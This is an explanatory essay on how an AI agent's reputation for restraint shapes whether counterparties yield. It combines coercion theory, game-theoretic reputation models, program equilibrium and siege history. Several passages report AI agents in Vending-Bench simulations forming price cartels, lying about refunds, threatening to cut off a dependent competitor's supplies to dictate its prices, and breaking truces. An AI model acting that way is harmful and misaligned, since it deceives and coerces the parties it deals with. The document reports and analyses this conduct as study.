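# How an AI agent's reputation for restraint shapes what its counterparties choose to do

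## What a reputation for restraint is and what the other side has to decide

An agent has a reputation for restraint when others expect it, because of its past behavior, to hold back from a harm it could inflict or an advantage it could take. The agent may be a state, an army, a company or an AI system that trades and negotiates on someone's behalf. Such a reputation can make others more willing to give in or more willing to hold out, because people who expect mercy have less to fear from either choice. Scholars of coercion, the use of threats to change what others do, have mostly studied how to make holding out frightening. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that these scholars have neglected how to make giving in safe.

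One small example comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market run by the testing company Andon Labs, in which several AI agents each manage a vending machine at the same location and can email one another. Each agent is told to earn more than its competitors and warned that after a year only the most profitable will keep operating and the rest will face shutdown. In April 2026, Anthropic described one such contest in the system card, or developer's report, for its new model Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of the model turned a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply to dictate the customer's prices.

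A customer in that position can charge what the supplier wants or refuse. If it refuses, it keeps control of its prices but may lose its stock. If it agrees, it gives up that control and may lose its stock anyway, because the contest rewards the supplier for finishing ahead of the customer. Whether a supplier with a record of mercy would get its way more often than one with a record of ruining its customers depends on whether the merciful supplier spared customers who complied or customers who refused.

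### Threats, assurances and two kinds of restraint

The counterparty is the person, state or AI agent that must decide how to act towards the agent whose reputation is in question. Here it is the dependent customer. The supplier's warning is a threat, a statement of what will happen if the counterparty refuses. A promise to keep delivering once the customer complies would be an assurance, a statement of what will not happen if the counterparty complies. The concession is what the counterparty gives up by complying. Here it is control of the customer's own prices, and in other settings it may be territory, a fortress or a soldier's weapons.

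Restraint means not inflicting a harm or taking an advantage when one could. An agent shows restraint after compliance when it spares those who have yielded or cooperated. It shows leniency, or restraint after defiance, when it spares those who have resisted or cheated. Everyday words such as "merciful" cover both, and arguments about mercy go wrong when they don't distinguish the two. For example, a general who protects every garrison that surrenders but storms every garrison that fights always shows restraint after compliance and never shows leniency.

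An agent's reputation is what others expect it to do, based on what it or others of its kind have done before. Cebul and colleagues use "reputation for restraint" to mean only restraint after the other side complies. A state with this reputation is expected to keep the agreements its threats have won and make no further demands on those who gave way. They distinguish this from a reputation for honesty. A state that does nothing when its bluff is called has shown that its threats are unreliable, but it may still keep every agreement it signs, and others may still feel safe yielding to it.

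### The counterparty's decision

Cebul and colleagues describe a rational target of coercion as considering both how likely the challenger is to carry out its threat if the target resists and how likely it is to hold back if the target complies. They combine the two likelihoods in a simple formula.

Let the counterparty hold a stake worth V, which it keeps if it resists and loses if it yields. Let H be the harm that the agent can do, r the probability that this harm falls on the counterparty if it resists, and m the probability that it falls if the counterparty yields. Resisting is then worth V − rH on average, and yielding is worth −mH. Yielding is the better choice when −mH is greater than V − rH, which rearranges to:

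(r − m)H > V

The counterparty compares what it must give up with the harm that yielding would avert. A high r alone is not enough to make it yield, because if m is nearly as high, yielding averts almost nothing. Thomas Schelling made this point in the 1960s when he wrote that every threat needs a matching assurance.

If the stake is 10 and the harm is 30, the counterparty yields only if r − m exceeds 10/30, or one third. The counterparty's expectations depend on the type of agent. A merciless agent harms the counterparty whether it yields or resists, a lenient agent never harms it, and a conditional agent harms it only if it resists. The probabilities below allow some room for error and bad luck.

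| Agent | r | m | Harm averted by yielding, (r − m)H | Value of resisting | Value of yielding | Counterparty's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merciless | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3 | −17 | −24 | Resists |
| Lenient | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 7 | −1.5 | Resists |
| Conditional | 0.9 | 0.05 | 25.5 | −17 | −1.5 | Yields |

The counterparty resists the lenient agent because it has little to fear from doing so, and resists the merciless agent because it expects to lose more by giving up (24) than by fighting (17). Resisting the conditional agent is exactly as dangerous as resisting the merciless one, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from m.

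The same numbers show how restrained the agent must be toward those who yield and how lenient it can be toward those who resist. With r fixed at 0.9, the merciless agent would start to win concessions once it brought m below about 0.57, so it would have to become noticeably gentler to those who yield but could still be harsh. Leniency toward those who resist lowers r, which weakens the incentive to yield. The conditional agent could let r fall from 0.9 to about 0.39 and still get compliance, which means it could spare about six in ten of those who resist. If the stake rises to 20, however, r must stay above about 0.72, so the agent can spare fewer than three in ten. Once V exceeds H, no reputation will make yielding worthwhile.

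The formula treats the harm as the same size in both cases, but a counterparty that yields often risks a further demand rather than the punishment originally threatened. Using separate values of H for the two cases would fix this. It is harder to tell whether r and m move independently, since both are the counterparty's beliefs and one act may change both. Cebul and colleagues hold that a challenger can build a reputation for restraint without weakening its threats, because the two depend on conduct in different situations. They make an exception for cases where observers draw a broader conclusion, such as that the challenger has no honour, which would make both its threats and its assurances less credible. If observers commonly reason this way and take mercy to the defeated as a sign of general softness, then restraint after compliance also lowers r. Finding out how often that happens would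 take evidence about how real counterparties respond.

### Cooperation instead of surrender

In many dealings, neither side makes a demand or surrenders. Two traders may each deliver what they promised or cheat, and neither can ruin the other. The usual model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, which de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) used to test language models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*. Two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In the commonly used version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

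Defecting gets a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. But if both defect, they get 1 each when they could have had 3. In a single round between strangers, the payoffs give neither player a reason to cooperate. The same is true in theory for any fixed number of rounds, although de Melo and colleagues note that people often cooperate in practice.

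Here, an agent shows restraint after compliance when it passes up the payoff of 5 it could get by defecting against a cooperating partner, and leniency when it cooperates with a partner who has just defected. "Generous" strategies do both, while "extortion" strategies cooperate just enough to keep the partner cooperating and take the larger share.

Over a long series of rounds, the counterparty's best policy again depends on the difference between two probabilities. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p after the counterparty has cooperated, and with probability q after it has defected. A counterparty that always cooperates earns an average of 3p a round. One that always defects earns 5 when the agent cooperates and 1 when it does not, for an average of 1 + 4q. Against an agent that never cooperates, steady cooperation earns 0 and steady defection earns 1. Against an agent that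 always cooperates, they earn 3 and 5. Of these three agents, only one that repays like with like (p = 1, q = 0) makes steady cooperation better than steady defection, at 3 against 1, and a counterparty that defects against it every other round averages only 2.5.

A merciless reputation and an indiscriminately kind one therefore both fail in the prisoner's dilemma, as they do in the surrender case. In the surrender case, the other side only refuses a lenient agent's demand, but in the prisoner's dilemma it exploits the agent round after round.

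A reputation can also reach the counterparty before any dealings begin. Before the first round, De Melo and colleagues told their models that the other player was cooperative, competitive or of unknown character. Once the counterparty can watch the player's moves, it has to decide how much to trust that description.

### What carries an AI agent's reputation

A counterparty that estimates r and m from past conduct assumes that the agent it faces is the one that made the record. That assumption needs some care even with states. Cebul and colleagues note that a reputation may attach to a leader or to the state itself, and that it fades as old conduct becomes less informative, though a single striking act may be enough to create one.

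With an AI agent, the instance, the model version and the company that deploys it can each have a record, and any of them can change while the others stay the same. An instance is one running agent with its own memory and instructions, such as a program that handles one firm's purchasing. The model version is the trained system underneath, which may drive many instances at once. The company chooses the model and writes the instructions.

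Users tend to focus on the instance rather than the underlying model. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes a personal agent whose user still treats it as the same agent after it moves from a laptop to a server and its model is replaced. The paper places the agent's continuity in its identity, memory and code, with the model as a replaceable part. That view may be reasonable for keeping a task going, but an experiment by Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, indicates that it is risky for predicting conduct.

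In one experiment, researchers gave three different models the same persona and the same memory of three past occasions on which the agent had resisted pressure to cut corners. Each agent said how it would handle a clash between policy and pressure, then faced such a clash in one of 12 regulated fields, and then had its decision challenged. Across 5,760 runs, every model professed full compliance, but their decisions under pressure differed. Only some swaps of model changed the agent's conduct significantly. The persona and memory greatly improved one model's compliance but barely improved that of the other two. The experiment tested obedience to rules, so it does not show that mercy towards a counterparty would vary in the same way. It does show that a counterparty may be unable to tell from an agent's history or assurances that a different model now makes its decisions.

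Changing an agent's instructions can have a similar effect, even if the model stays the same. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that agents kept an assigned persona only while it remained in the system prompt, the standing instruction from whoever runs the agent. When the prompt no longer included the persona, it lapsed on the second turn and the agent returned to the model's default identity, even with as many as 15 turns of conversation in its history. The lapse could happen without any visible sign. A counterparty normally cannot read the system prompt, so a company could replace "keep every agreement" with "maximise profit" overnight without changing the agent's name or record.

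Earlier models' records have been a poor guide to their successors, which have behaved both better and worse. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview engaged in practices such as forming price cartels, lying about refunds and using control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these, Opus 4.8 showed only price-fixing, and less of it. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the next model, Claude Fable 5, again planning to turn a competitor into a dependent customer. In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. That is too few runs to establish the size of the gap, but the return of the dependency scheme is hard to reconcile with a steady trend towards restraint. A record may also describe a different version of the same model.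 Andon Labs tested an early version of Mythos Preview and never had access to the final one, which Anthropic expected to behave at least modestly better.

Sometimes a counterparty can't tell which model version it is dealing with. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later Andon Labs contest in which three models from different developers emailed each other under pseudonyms. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while the other two models broke two and one. A rival could learn from a pseudonym's earlier dealings in the same run, but the pseudonym didn't reveal how that model had behaved anywhere else.

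The company behind an agent usually lasts longer than its models and prompts, which affects incentives as well as information. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as a form of capital. In its model, better ratings and a longer track record bring an agent more business. At any point the agent can carry on honestly, or it can cheat once, keep part of what clients have entrusted to it and start again with a damaged or new identity. Cheating is profitable when the one-off gain exceeds the lost future income plus the cost of starting over. Where a new identity costs little and trust returns quickly, a good record does little to deter cheating, and can even make it more tempting because a trusted agent handles more that is worth taking. By the same logic, an agent could honour many small surrenders and then exploit a large one.

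Gatta and colleagues apply the model to ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard that gives AI agents public registries of identity and reputation but lets anyone create new identities. As a remedy, they suggest a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. The deposit is a form of commitment, which means anything that makes an agent carry out a stated policy even when it would gain by breaking it. A company that courts and customers can identify provides another form, because it cannot leave its past behind as easily as software can.

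Some observers may ignore all these distinctions. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) suggests that people may see AI systems as all alike, so that a moral transgression by one counts against all of them. Other agents' transgressions would then raise the value of m that a restrained agent starts with.

A counterparty that doubts the agent's record can discount it. Suppose a counterparty facing the conditional agent believes with probability c that the record still describes the agent, and otherwise expects harm to be equally likely whether the counterparty yields or resists. The gap between r and m then falls from 0.85 to 0.85c. If the harm is 30, the counterparty yields over a stake of 10 when c exceeds about 0.39, but over a stake of 20 only when c exceeds about 0.78. Doubt about who now holds a reputation therefore matters most when the agent is asking for a lot.

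Evidence on how counterparties respond to restraint comes from game theory, the history of surrender, and disputes between states. More recent evidence comes from people playing against programs, from language models facing scripted opponents and each other, from learning agents, and from soldiers surrendering to drones and ground robots in Ukraine.

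## The theory of threats, promises and sparing those who yield

A promise to spare those who yield matters most before they yield. Once a garrison has opened its gates, or a firm has let a supplier dictate its prices, the agent that made the promise has what it asked for and may gain more by breaking its word than by keeping it. A counterparty that foresees this will resist, even if the agent means to keep its promise. Strategists and game theorists have found that whether a counterparty can rely on such a promise depends largely on how many future surrenders the agent would lose by breaking it.

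### Why a threat needs a safe way out

The standard account is by the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). He writes that the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice. "One more step and I shoot" stops an intruder only if he believes that stopping will prevent the shot, since otherwise he might as well keep walking. Schelling also gives the example of a parent whose vague threat of anger makes some impression on one child until another points out that Daddy is already mad.

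Schelling separates deterrence, which aims to keep the other side from starting something, from compellence, which aims to make it act. Assurances are easier to believe in deterrence, because as long as the other side stays put and the agent doesn't shoot, the other side can see the agent keeping its word. Someone who says "move back a mile and I won't shoot" is also promising not to demand a second mile, and nothing yet shows that they will keep that promise. Schelling thought such an assurance hard to demonstrate in advance, except perhaps through a long record of keeping one's word. A reputation for restraint after compliance therefore matters most when an agent demands surrender, territory or lower prices, which are all forms of compellence. Schelling finds the same need in ordinary life, where governments must make an amnesty credible before rebels will lay down their arms, and libraries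 forgive fines to get their books back.

A threat without a believable assurance can also backfire because, as Schelling points out, an enemy who expects an attack whatever it does has a reason to strike first. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the book, he adds that victims change their behavior because they expect more violence, so they have to know what will bring it on and what will stop it. A massacre may therefore help the attacker if the next town concludes that resistance is fatal, but not if it concludes that nobody survives either way.

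In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, the game theorist Roger Myerson (2018) says that deterrence needs two reputations, one for resolve when provoked and one for restraint when accommodated. He measures a threat's deterrent value as the chance of punishment after provocation minus the chance without it, which is the r − m of the decision formula. People often say that appeasement only encourages further demands, but Myerson observes that a state issuing threats is asking to be appeased, so it should not want its adversaries to believe this about it.

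A state's strength determines which of the two reputations is harder for it to get. A weak state has to convince others that it would fight, while a strong one has to convince them that it won't use its strength opportunistically. Myerson thinks the strong state's problem is worst for the most powerful country in the world, and that the country's own voters make the problem harder to solve because they tend to trust their leaders and so see reassuring an adversary as weakness. In an earlier monograph, *Force and Restraint in Strategic Deterrence* (2007), he concluded that international limits on a great power's use of force may increase its influence.

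Myerson also describes a case in which restraint can work without any threat. Sometimes an adversary plans to do harm only because it must punish an earlier attack to keep its own threats credible. A believable promise not to attack again could then remove its reason to act.

### The temptation after surrender

Threats and promises both commit an agent to something it may later prefer not to do. Carrying out a failed threat usually leaves the agent worse off and no longer achieves the threat's purpose. If the threat works, keeping the accompanying promise means giving up whatever the agent could now take from a counterparty that has disarmed. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, treats both as problems of binding oneself. He notes that corporations count being sued as a legal privilege, because nobody would lend to or sign a contract with a firm that no court could hold to its word.

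When no court can enforce a promise, two sides may fail to reach a bargain that both want. A kidnapper, for example, may want to free a prisoner but be unable to trust the prisoner to stay silent. Schelling suggests breaking a large promise into a series of small ones, and Myerson similarly suggests that small reciprocal rewards early on build confidence in larger ones later. Splitting a promise helps because any single betrayal gains less and still puts the rest of the relationship at risk. Debts can easily be repaid and troops withdrawn in stages, but a fortress or a soldier's rifle is usually handed over all at once, so the agent's future dealings with others become the main check on betrayal.

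### Promises with no last round

Suppose an agent makes demands of one counterparty after another, with no known end. If it breaks its word to one of them, it gains g at once. Every later counterparty learns of the betrayal and refuses to yield, so the agent loses L in each later round. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight the agent gives to the next round compared with this one. It covers impatience and the chance that there will be no next round.

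The agent loses dL in the next round, d²L in the one after, and so on forever. These losses add up to dL/(1 − d), so the agent keeps its word when:

g ≤ dL/(1 − d)

This rearranges to d ≥ g/(g + L). If the agent gains 4 from a betrayal and loses 1 from each surrender it no longer receives, d must be at least 0.8. If d reflects only the chance of another round, and not impatience, then at d = 0.8 there will be four more rounds on average, and losing 1 in each cancels the gain of 4.

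How widely news of the betrayal spreads matters as much as patience. If only half of the later counterparties hear about it, L falls to 0.5 and d must rise to about 0.89. The size of the temptation also matters. With L at 1, an agent with d at 0.9 would turn down a gain of up to 9 to keep its promise, but would break it for a gain of 10.

Repetition makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it. If no counterparty would yield in future anyway, the agent has no future surrenders to lose by betraying one now, so L is zero and any profitable betrayal is worth committing. Universal distrust is therefore as self-confirming as trust. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) found the same problem in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, where a firm faces an endless series of possible rivals. In one equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning alone, the firm credibly threatens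 every rival with a price war, but there are many other equilibria.

### Promises when the end is in sight

The argument above fails if everyone knows which round is the last. The economist Reinhard Selten showed this in 1978 with a chain store that has branches in many towns and faces one possible competitor in each. In any single town, the store earns more by sharing the market than by fighting a price war. In the last town, it has no later competitors to scare off, so it will share. The competitor in the second-to-last town can work out that a fight there would not change this, so it expects the store to share in its town too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the store never fights. This contradicts the seemingly obvious strategy of fighting the first few competitors to scare off the rest. Selten himself found the result hard to believe as a guide to conduct, and it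 became known as the chain-store paradox.

Promises of mercy break down in the same way. The last counterparty resists because it expects the agent to betray it once there is no one left to deal with. The counterparty before it then knows that the agent can't gain a later surrender by sparing it, so it resists too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier counterparty, back to the first.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, avoided Selten's conclusion by supposing that competitors see a slight chance that the store actually profits from fighting. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early, since giving in would reveal that it is ordinary. Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result by letting competitors suspect that the store follows a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. They stressed that Selten's reasoning requires everyone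 to know not only that the store is ordinary but also that everyone else knows it. Even a little uncertainty about what others know can make reputation matter again.

Adapting Kreps and Wilson's model from fighting to keeping promises gives exact figures for how much counterparties must trust an agent before they yield. Suppose that the agent punishes resistance with probability r = 0.9, and that the stake V is one third of the harm H. Counterparties know both facts, but not whether the agent is a committed promise-keeper, which never harms those who yield, or an opportunist, which harms them whenever it would benefit. Let x be the probability they assign to the agent being a promise-keeper. Each counterparty sees how the agent treated earlier ones.

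An opportunist will certainly betray the last counterparty. If that counterparty yields, it therefore suffers harm with probability 1 − x. It yields when r − (1 − x) is at least V/H, which means:

x ≥ 1 − r + V/H = 0.1 + 0.33 = 0.43

Call this threshold b. A single counterparty needs to give at least a 43% chance to the agent being a committed promise-keeper.

Suppose two counterparties are left and x is below 0.43. If the opportunist were certain to keep its word to the first, the last would learn nothing from a kept promise and would still be too doubtful to yield. The opportunist would have passed up a betrayal for no reward. If the opportunist were certain to break its word, a kept promise would prove that the agent was a promise-keeper. The last counterparty would then yield, so the opportunist would have done better to keep its word. The opportunist's behaviour is therefore stable only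 if it keeps its word some of the time, at the rate that makes a kept promise raise x to exactly 0.43.

Let k be the overall chance that the promise is kept, counting both kinds of agent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, a kept promise raises the belief from x to x/k. Setting x/k equal to b gives k = x/b. The current counterparty, like any other, needs at least a 43% chance of being spared, which is b, so it yields if x/b is at least b. This means x must be at least b², or about 0.19.

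With three counterparties left, a kept promise has to raise the belief only to 0.19, which is enough for the next counterparty to yield. The same steps give a threshold of b³, or about 0.08. Each additional counterparty cuts the trust required by more than half, so with nine left, one chance in a thousand is enough. Similarly, in Kreps and Wilson's chain-store model, a one-in-a-thousand suspicion keeps competitors out while more than ten towns remain.

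These thresholds hold only if the next surrender is worth more to the opportunist than betraying the present counterparty. With the earlier numbers, a surrender brings the agent 1 if it keeps its word and 5 if it doesn't. Betraying the present counterparty therefore gains it 4, while waiting to betray the next one gains it 5. An impatient agent values that later gain at 5d, which exceeds 4 only if d is above 0.8, the same figure as in endless repetition.

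The table shows an agent that will face ten counterparties, who initially see only a 5% chance that it is committed to keeping its promises. Each row assumes that the agent has kept every promise so far and that the current counterparty yields.

| Counterparties left | Belief that the agent is a promise-keeper | Chance that an opportunist keeps its word | Overall chance that the promise is kept |
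|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 5 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.43 |

For the first six rounds an opportunist behaves just like a promise-keeper, so counterparties' belief that the agent is a promise-keeper stays at 5%. They yield anyway, because they can see that an opportunist would still lose more than it gained by betraying them. Near the end, each kept promise makes the agent look more trustworthy, but the chance that it will keep the next one falls from 100% to 43%. The last three counterparties are indifferent between yielding and resisting. In the equilibrium each yields four times in five, which leaves the opportunist indifferent as well. If the agent betrays one counterparty, no later counterparty yields.

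The model therefore predicts that surrenders will come easily for a long time, with hesitation and betrayals appearing in the last few rounds. A contest with an announced closing date, such as the simulated vending market, would be a suitable place to look for this pattern.

In the chain store model, a store that competitors believe to be soft can still improve its reputation by fighting a competitor that enters. The adapted model gives an agent believed to be treacherous no such opportunity. If x starts below the threshold, the first counterparty resists, so the agent has no promise to keep. The next counterparty holds the same belief with one fewer round ahead, so it resists too. Even a committed promise-keeper can be stuck in this position for the whole series, because counterparties can learn how it treats those who yield only if one of them yields.

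In the chain-store models, the feared store ruins competitors that enter its market and does nothing to those that stay out. Readers sometimes overlook this condition and take the models as support for ruthlessness. The store needs no reputation for restraint to reassure firms that stay out, because it can't harm them. The models show that a little doubt can make a threat credible, but they don't address what happens when the agent can still harm those who comply.

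Kreps and Wilson acknowledge other limits. In their model, a single lapse destroys a reputation, and they suspect that this fragility is part of what makes reputations powerful. An opportunist that could pass off a betrayal as an accident would have less to lose. They also suspect that an analyst could get almost any result by choosing which small doubt the players start with. If counterparties suspected that the agent secretly liked being cruel to captives, rather than that it secretly had scruples, its first kept promises would affect their beliefs differently. We can't tell from theory alone which suspicion people start with.

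Counterparties may have reputations of their own to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's model, when a chain store and a single competitor each doubt the other's toughness, they play a game of chicken in which both accept losses to avoid looking weak. For the same reason, a counterparty that expects many more demands may fight even when it is likely to lose. The political scientist Todd Sechser explains weak states' resistance to strong ones this way.

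### How much a patient agent can gain

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a much more general result about a long-lived player that meets a series of short-lived opponents. The player's Stackelberg strategy is the fixed strategy that would give it the highest payoff if it could publicly commit to one. If opponents give some positive probability, however small, to the player being the kind that always follows this strategy, then in every equilibrium a sufficiently patient player gets a payoff close to what public commitment would have brought, or higher. If opponents rule out that possibility, a patient player could end up with a wide range of payoffs, including poor ones, as the economist Mihai Manea (2016) explains in lecture slides titled *Reputation*.

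The proof depends on a limit to how often counterparties can be surprised. Suppose, for the moment, that they could observe in every round how the agent would treat someone who yielded. Using the earlier figures, a counterparty refuses to yield only if it puts the chance of a kept promise below 43%. When it then sees that the agent would have kept its promise, Bayes' rule multiplies its belief that the agent is the promise-keeper by more than 2.3. If that belief starts at one in a thousand, this can happen at most eight times before it passes 43% and everyone yields. An agent that always keeps its promises therefore loses at most eight rounds. With d at 0.99, it loses less than 8% of the value of universal surrender. With d at 0.8, it could lose 83%, which is why the theorem is about patient players.

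In real surrenders the counterparty moves first, and observers see the agent's mercy only if someone yields. Levine and Fudenberg acknowledge that games with sequential moves need a weaker version of the result, because different strategies can look identical to observers. An army that would spare prisoners looks the same as one that would kill them as long as every garrison fights to the end. Celentani and colleagues (1996) showed that noise can help, because if chance occasionally triggers every reward and punishment in a player's strategy, opponents eventually learn the whole strategy. For example, if a garrison surrenders because its well has run dry and the army spares it, the army could start to gain a reputation for mercy that promises alone would not have given it.

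A long-lived player may also fail to build a reputation because the game ends too soon. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) examines games in which one side's action may end play for good, as when a successful attack on a currency topples the central bank defending it. The expected number of rounds may then be smaller than the number needed to convince anyone.

Where the theorem does apply, the agent can earn roughly what its best public commitment would bring. In a contest over concessions, that commitment is usually conditional, because counterparties have no reason to yield to an agent that is always merciless or always lenient. But an agent that wants to destroy its rivals or seize their property may not need their compliance, and Myerson notes that such an attacker would rather take its victims by surprise. Reputation also cannot secure cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma against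 a stranger who plays once and moves at the same time as the agent. A conditional policy works only if the partner will return or the agent can see the partner's move before replying.

Schelling and Myerson seem to disagree about whether such a policy should be predictable, but their positions appear compatible under the decision formula. Schelling allows that a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable can discourage people from exploiting loopholes, and compares it to a booby trap placed at random. Myerson warns that unpredictable belligerence frightens allies, and says the size of a threatened punishment should be clear. In the formula, punishing encroachments at random keeps r above zero, and it doesn't weaken the agent's assurances as long as those who stay behind the line are never punished.

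### What leniency costs

Leniency gives counterparties more reason to resist. If the harm, H, is 30, each ten-point fall in r, the likelihood that the agent punishes resistance, makes resisting worth 3 more to the counterparty. Leniency also raises the confidence a counterparty needs that the agent will spare those who yield. For a single counterparty, that confidence must be at least 1 − r + V/H, so it rises by one point for each point that r falls.

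The next table keeps V/H at one third and varies how often the agent punishes resistance. The last column shows how many counterparties must remain, including the one deciding, for a 5% belief that the agent is the promise-keeper to secure a surrender.

| Chance of punishing resistance (r) | Trust needed with one counterparty left | Trust needed with two left | Counterparties needed at 5% trust |
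|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 44 |

If r falls below one third, resisting is better even for a counterparty that is certain of mercy after surrender. Above one third, an agent with a spotless record can be lenient because counterparties already believe its promises, while an unknown agent needs a long future to make up for its leniency. The table assumes that the counterparty knows r and learns nothing about m from the agent's leniency. If seeing an agent spare resisters led counterparties to expect that it would also spare those who yield, leniency would create some of the extra trust it requires.

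The severity of a punishment matters as well as its frequency. For a counterparty that judges by average outcomes, halving the punishment has the same effect as halving its probability, so an agent can respond mildly every time. Schelling recommends something like this against "salami tactics", in which an adversary advances by steps too small to provoke a response. A donor that threatens to end all aid over any misuse of funds may not be believed, but one that cuts aid a little for each small misuse can show early on that it means what it says. Schelling also thinks some tolerance is inevitable, since nobody starts a war over a few drunken soldiers who wander across a border.

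An agent can also forgive some defections in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs given earlier, an agent that sees its partner's move before replying and always rewards cooperation can forgive nearly half of its partner's defections before the partner does better by defecting than by cooperating.

### When an assurance changes the outcome

Schelling and Myerson hold that every threat needs an assurance. The political scientists Kydd and McManus conclude in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017) that states need to give an assurance only when war would break out without it. In their model, that can happen when power is shifting, or when the two sides place too little value on compromises. Threats are widely useful in the model because there is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat helps a state get a better deal within that range.

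Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each. The stronger would win a war with probability 0.6, and each would lose 10 from fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 50 to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker, so both would prefer any settlement that gives the stronger between 50 and 70. If the stronger state's leader publicly threatens war and would lose 10 politically by backing down, that state will hold out for at least 60 and get a better deal without either side promising anything.

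Now suppose that the land contains the weaker state's fortifications, and that handing over a share of it would raise the stronger state's chance of winning to 0.9. War would then be worth 80 to the stronger state, and it would reopen any settlement that gave it less. The weaker state expects to end up with no more than 20, and fighting now is worth 30, so it fights. An assurance can prevent this war if the stronger state's leader would lose enough by breaking it. If the leader would lose 20 by going back on a public promise, a later war would be worth only 60, and a settlement of 60 to 40 would last. Cebul and colleagues summarise the model as showing that assurances work by lowering the smallest share that the challenger will accept.

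The disagreement with Schelling is smaller than it looks. In the first case, the counterparty also needs to believe that the agreement will hold, but it can safely comply without a promise or a track record because the stronger state has no reason to break the agreement. A reputation for restraint becomes valuable when yielding makes the counterparty more vulnerable, as when a garrison disarms or a shop comes to depend on one supplier.

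Cebul and colleagues object that the model relies on domestic audiences punishing leaders who break their promises, an effect whose strength other researchers dispute. They consider this an indirect explanation of why a promise is credible, and emphasise the challenger's power and past restraint instead. The model also allows for false assurances. Kydd and McManus apply it to the 1938 crisis over the Sudetenland, the Czechoslovak border region that Hitler demanded, and to Cold War Europe.

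### Promises written into a program

Software offers a kind of commitment that doesn't depend on future rounds. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player might submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text matches its own exactly and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player that switches to any other program meets defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this type can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone.

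In the case of surrender, an agent could publish a program that withholds harm if the counterparty yields and inflicts it with probability 0.9 if the counterparty resists. A counterparty that could read and trust this program would know r and m without a record of the agent's past behavior. The agent would also avoid the problem that nobody yields because nobody has seen it keep a promise.

Schelling's 1956 essay on human negotiators sets out most of the conditions such a program would have to meet. He argues that a commitment works only if the other side can see it and the person making it cannot easily undo it. One of his examples is a house buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller may have to accept that price, unless the seller can find the third party and pay to have the bet cancelled. A published program is a similarly weak commitment if its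 owner can replace it after the surrender, switch it off, or do the harm through some other system. The counterparty has to know that the text it read is the program that will run, and that this program controls everything that could harm the counterparty.

The counterparty must also be able to work out what the program will do. This is easy if the program is a few lines that compare two texts, although such a program would treat a well-meaning partner as an enemy over a single altered character. It is much harder if a large language model drives the agent, because the model's behavior depends on billions of numerical settings that nobody can read as a list of rules. Publishing the agent's instructions would help only as far as the model reliably follows them. It might be more practical to let the model negotiate while a short, readable program controls what is at stake. For example, the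 program could automatically release a deposit to the counterparty if the agent cuts off the counterparty's supplies.

Readable programs would not necessarily favour the side making threats. Schelling imagines a society in which anyone can make a binding offer by saying "cross my heart". Whoever speaks first wins, and if two people bind themselves by letters that cross in the post, both are stuck with incompatible demands. A counterparty that can also publish a program might commit to refusing every demand before the agent makes one. The agent's threat would then gain it nothing, and if the agent's program were already fixed, both sides would suffer the harm they had hoped to avoid.

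## What besiegers, pirates and armies gained or lost by giving quarter

Siege custom in early modern Europe gave garrisons some of the assurance that a published program binding the besieger to spare them would have given. Quarter means sparing the life of an enemy who surrenders, and a garrison could expect it until the attackers had to storm the walls. The besieger called on the town to surrender, offered terms, and usually repeated the offer once his guns had breached the walls. A governor who accepted could often march his men out with their weapons. If he refused and the attackers fought their way in, custom allowed them to kill the garrison and plunder the town.

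This was a conditional policy, with a high chance of harm for those who held out to the end (r) and a low one for those who yielded in time (m). A governor could partly rely on it even if he knew nothing about the general outside. The besieger's own troops made it less reliable, because soldiers who hoped for plunder lost their chance when a town surrendered. A general who promised protection therefore had to restrain men who had a reason to break his word.

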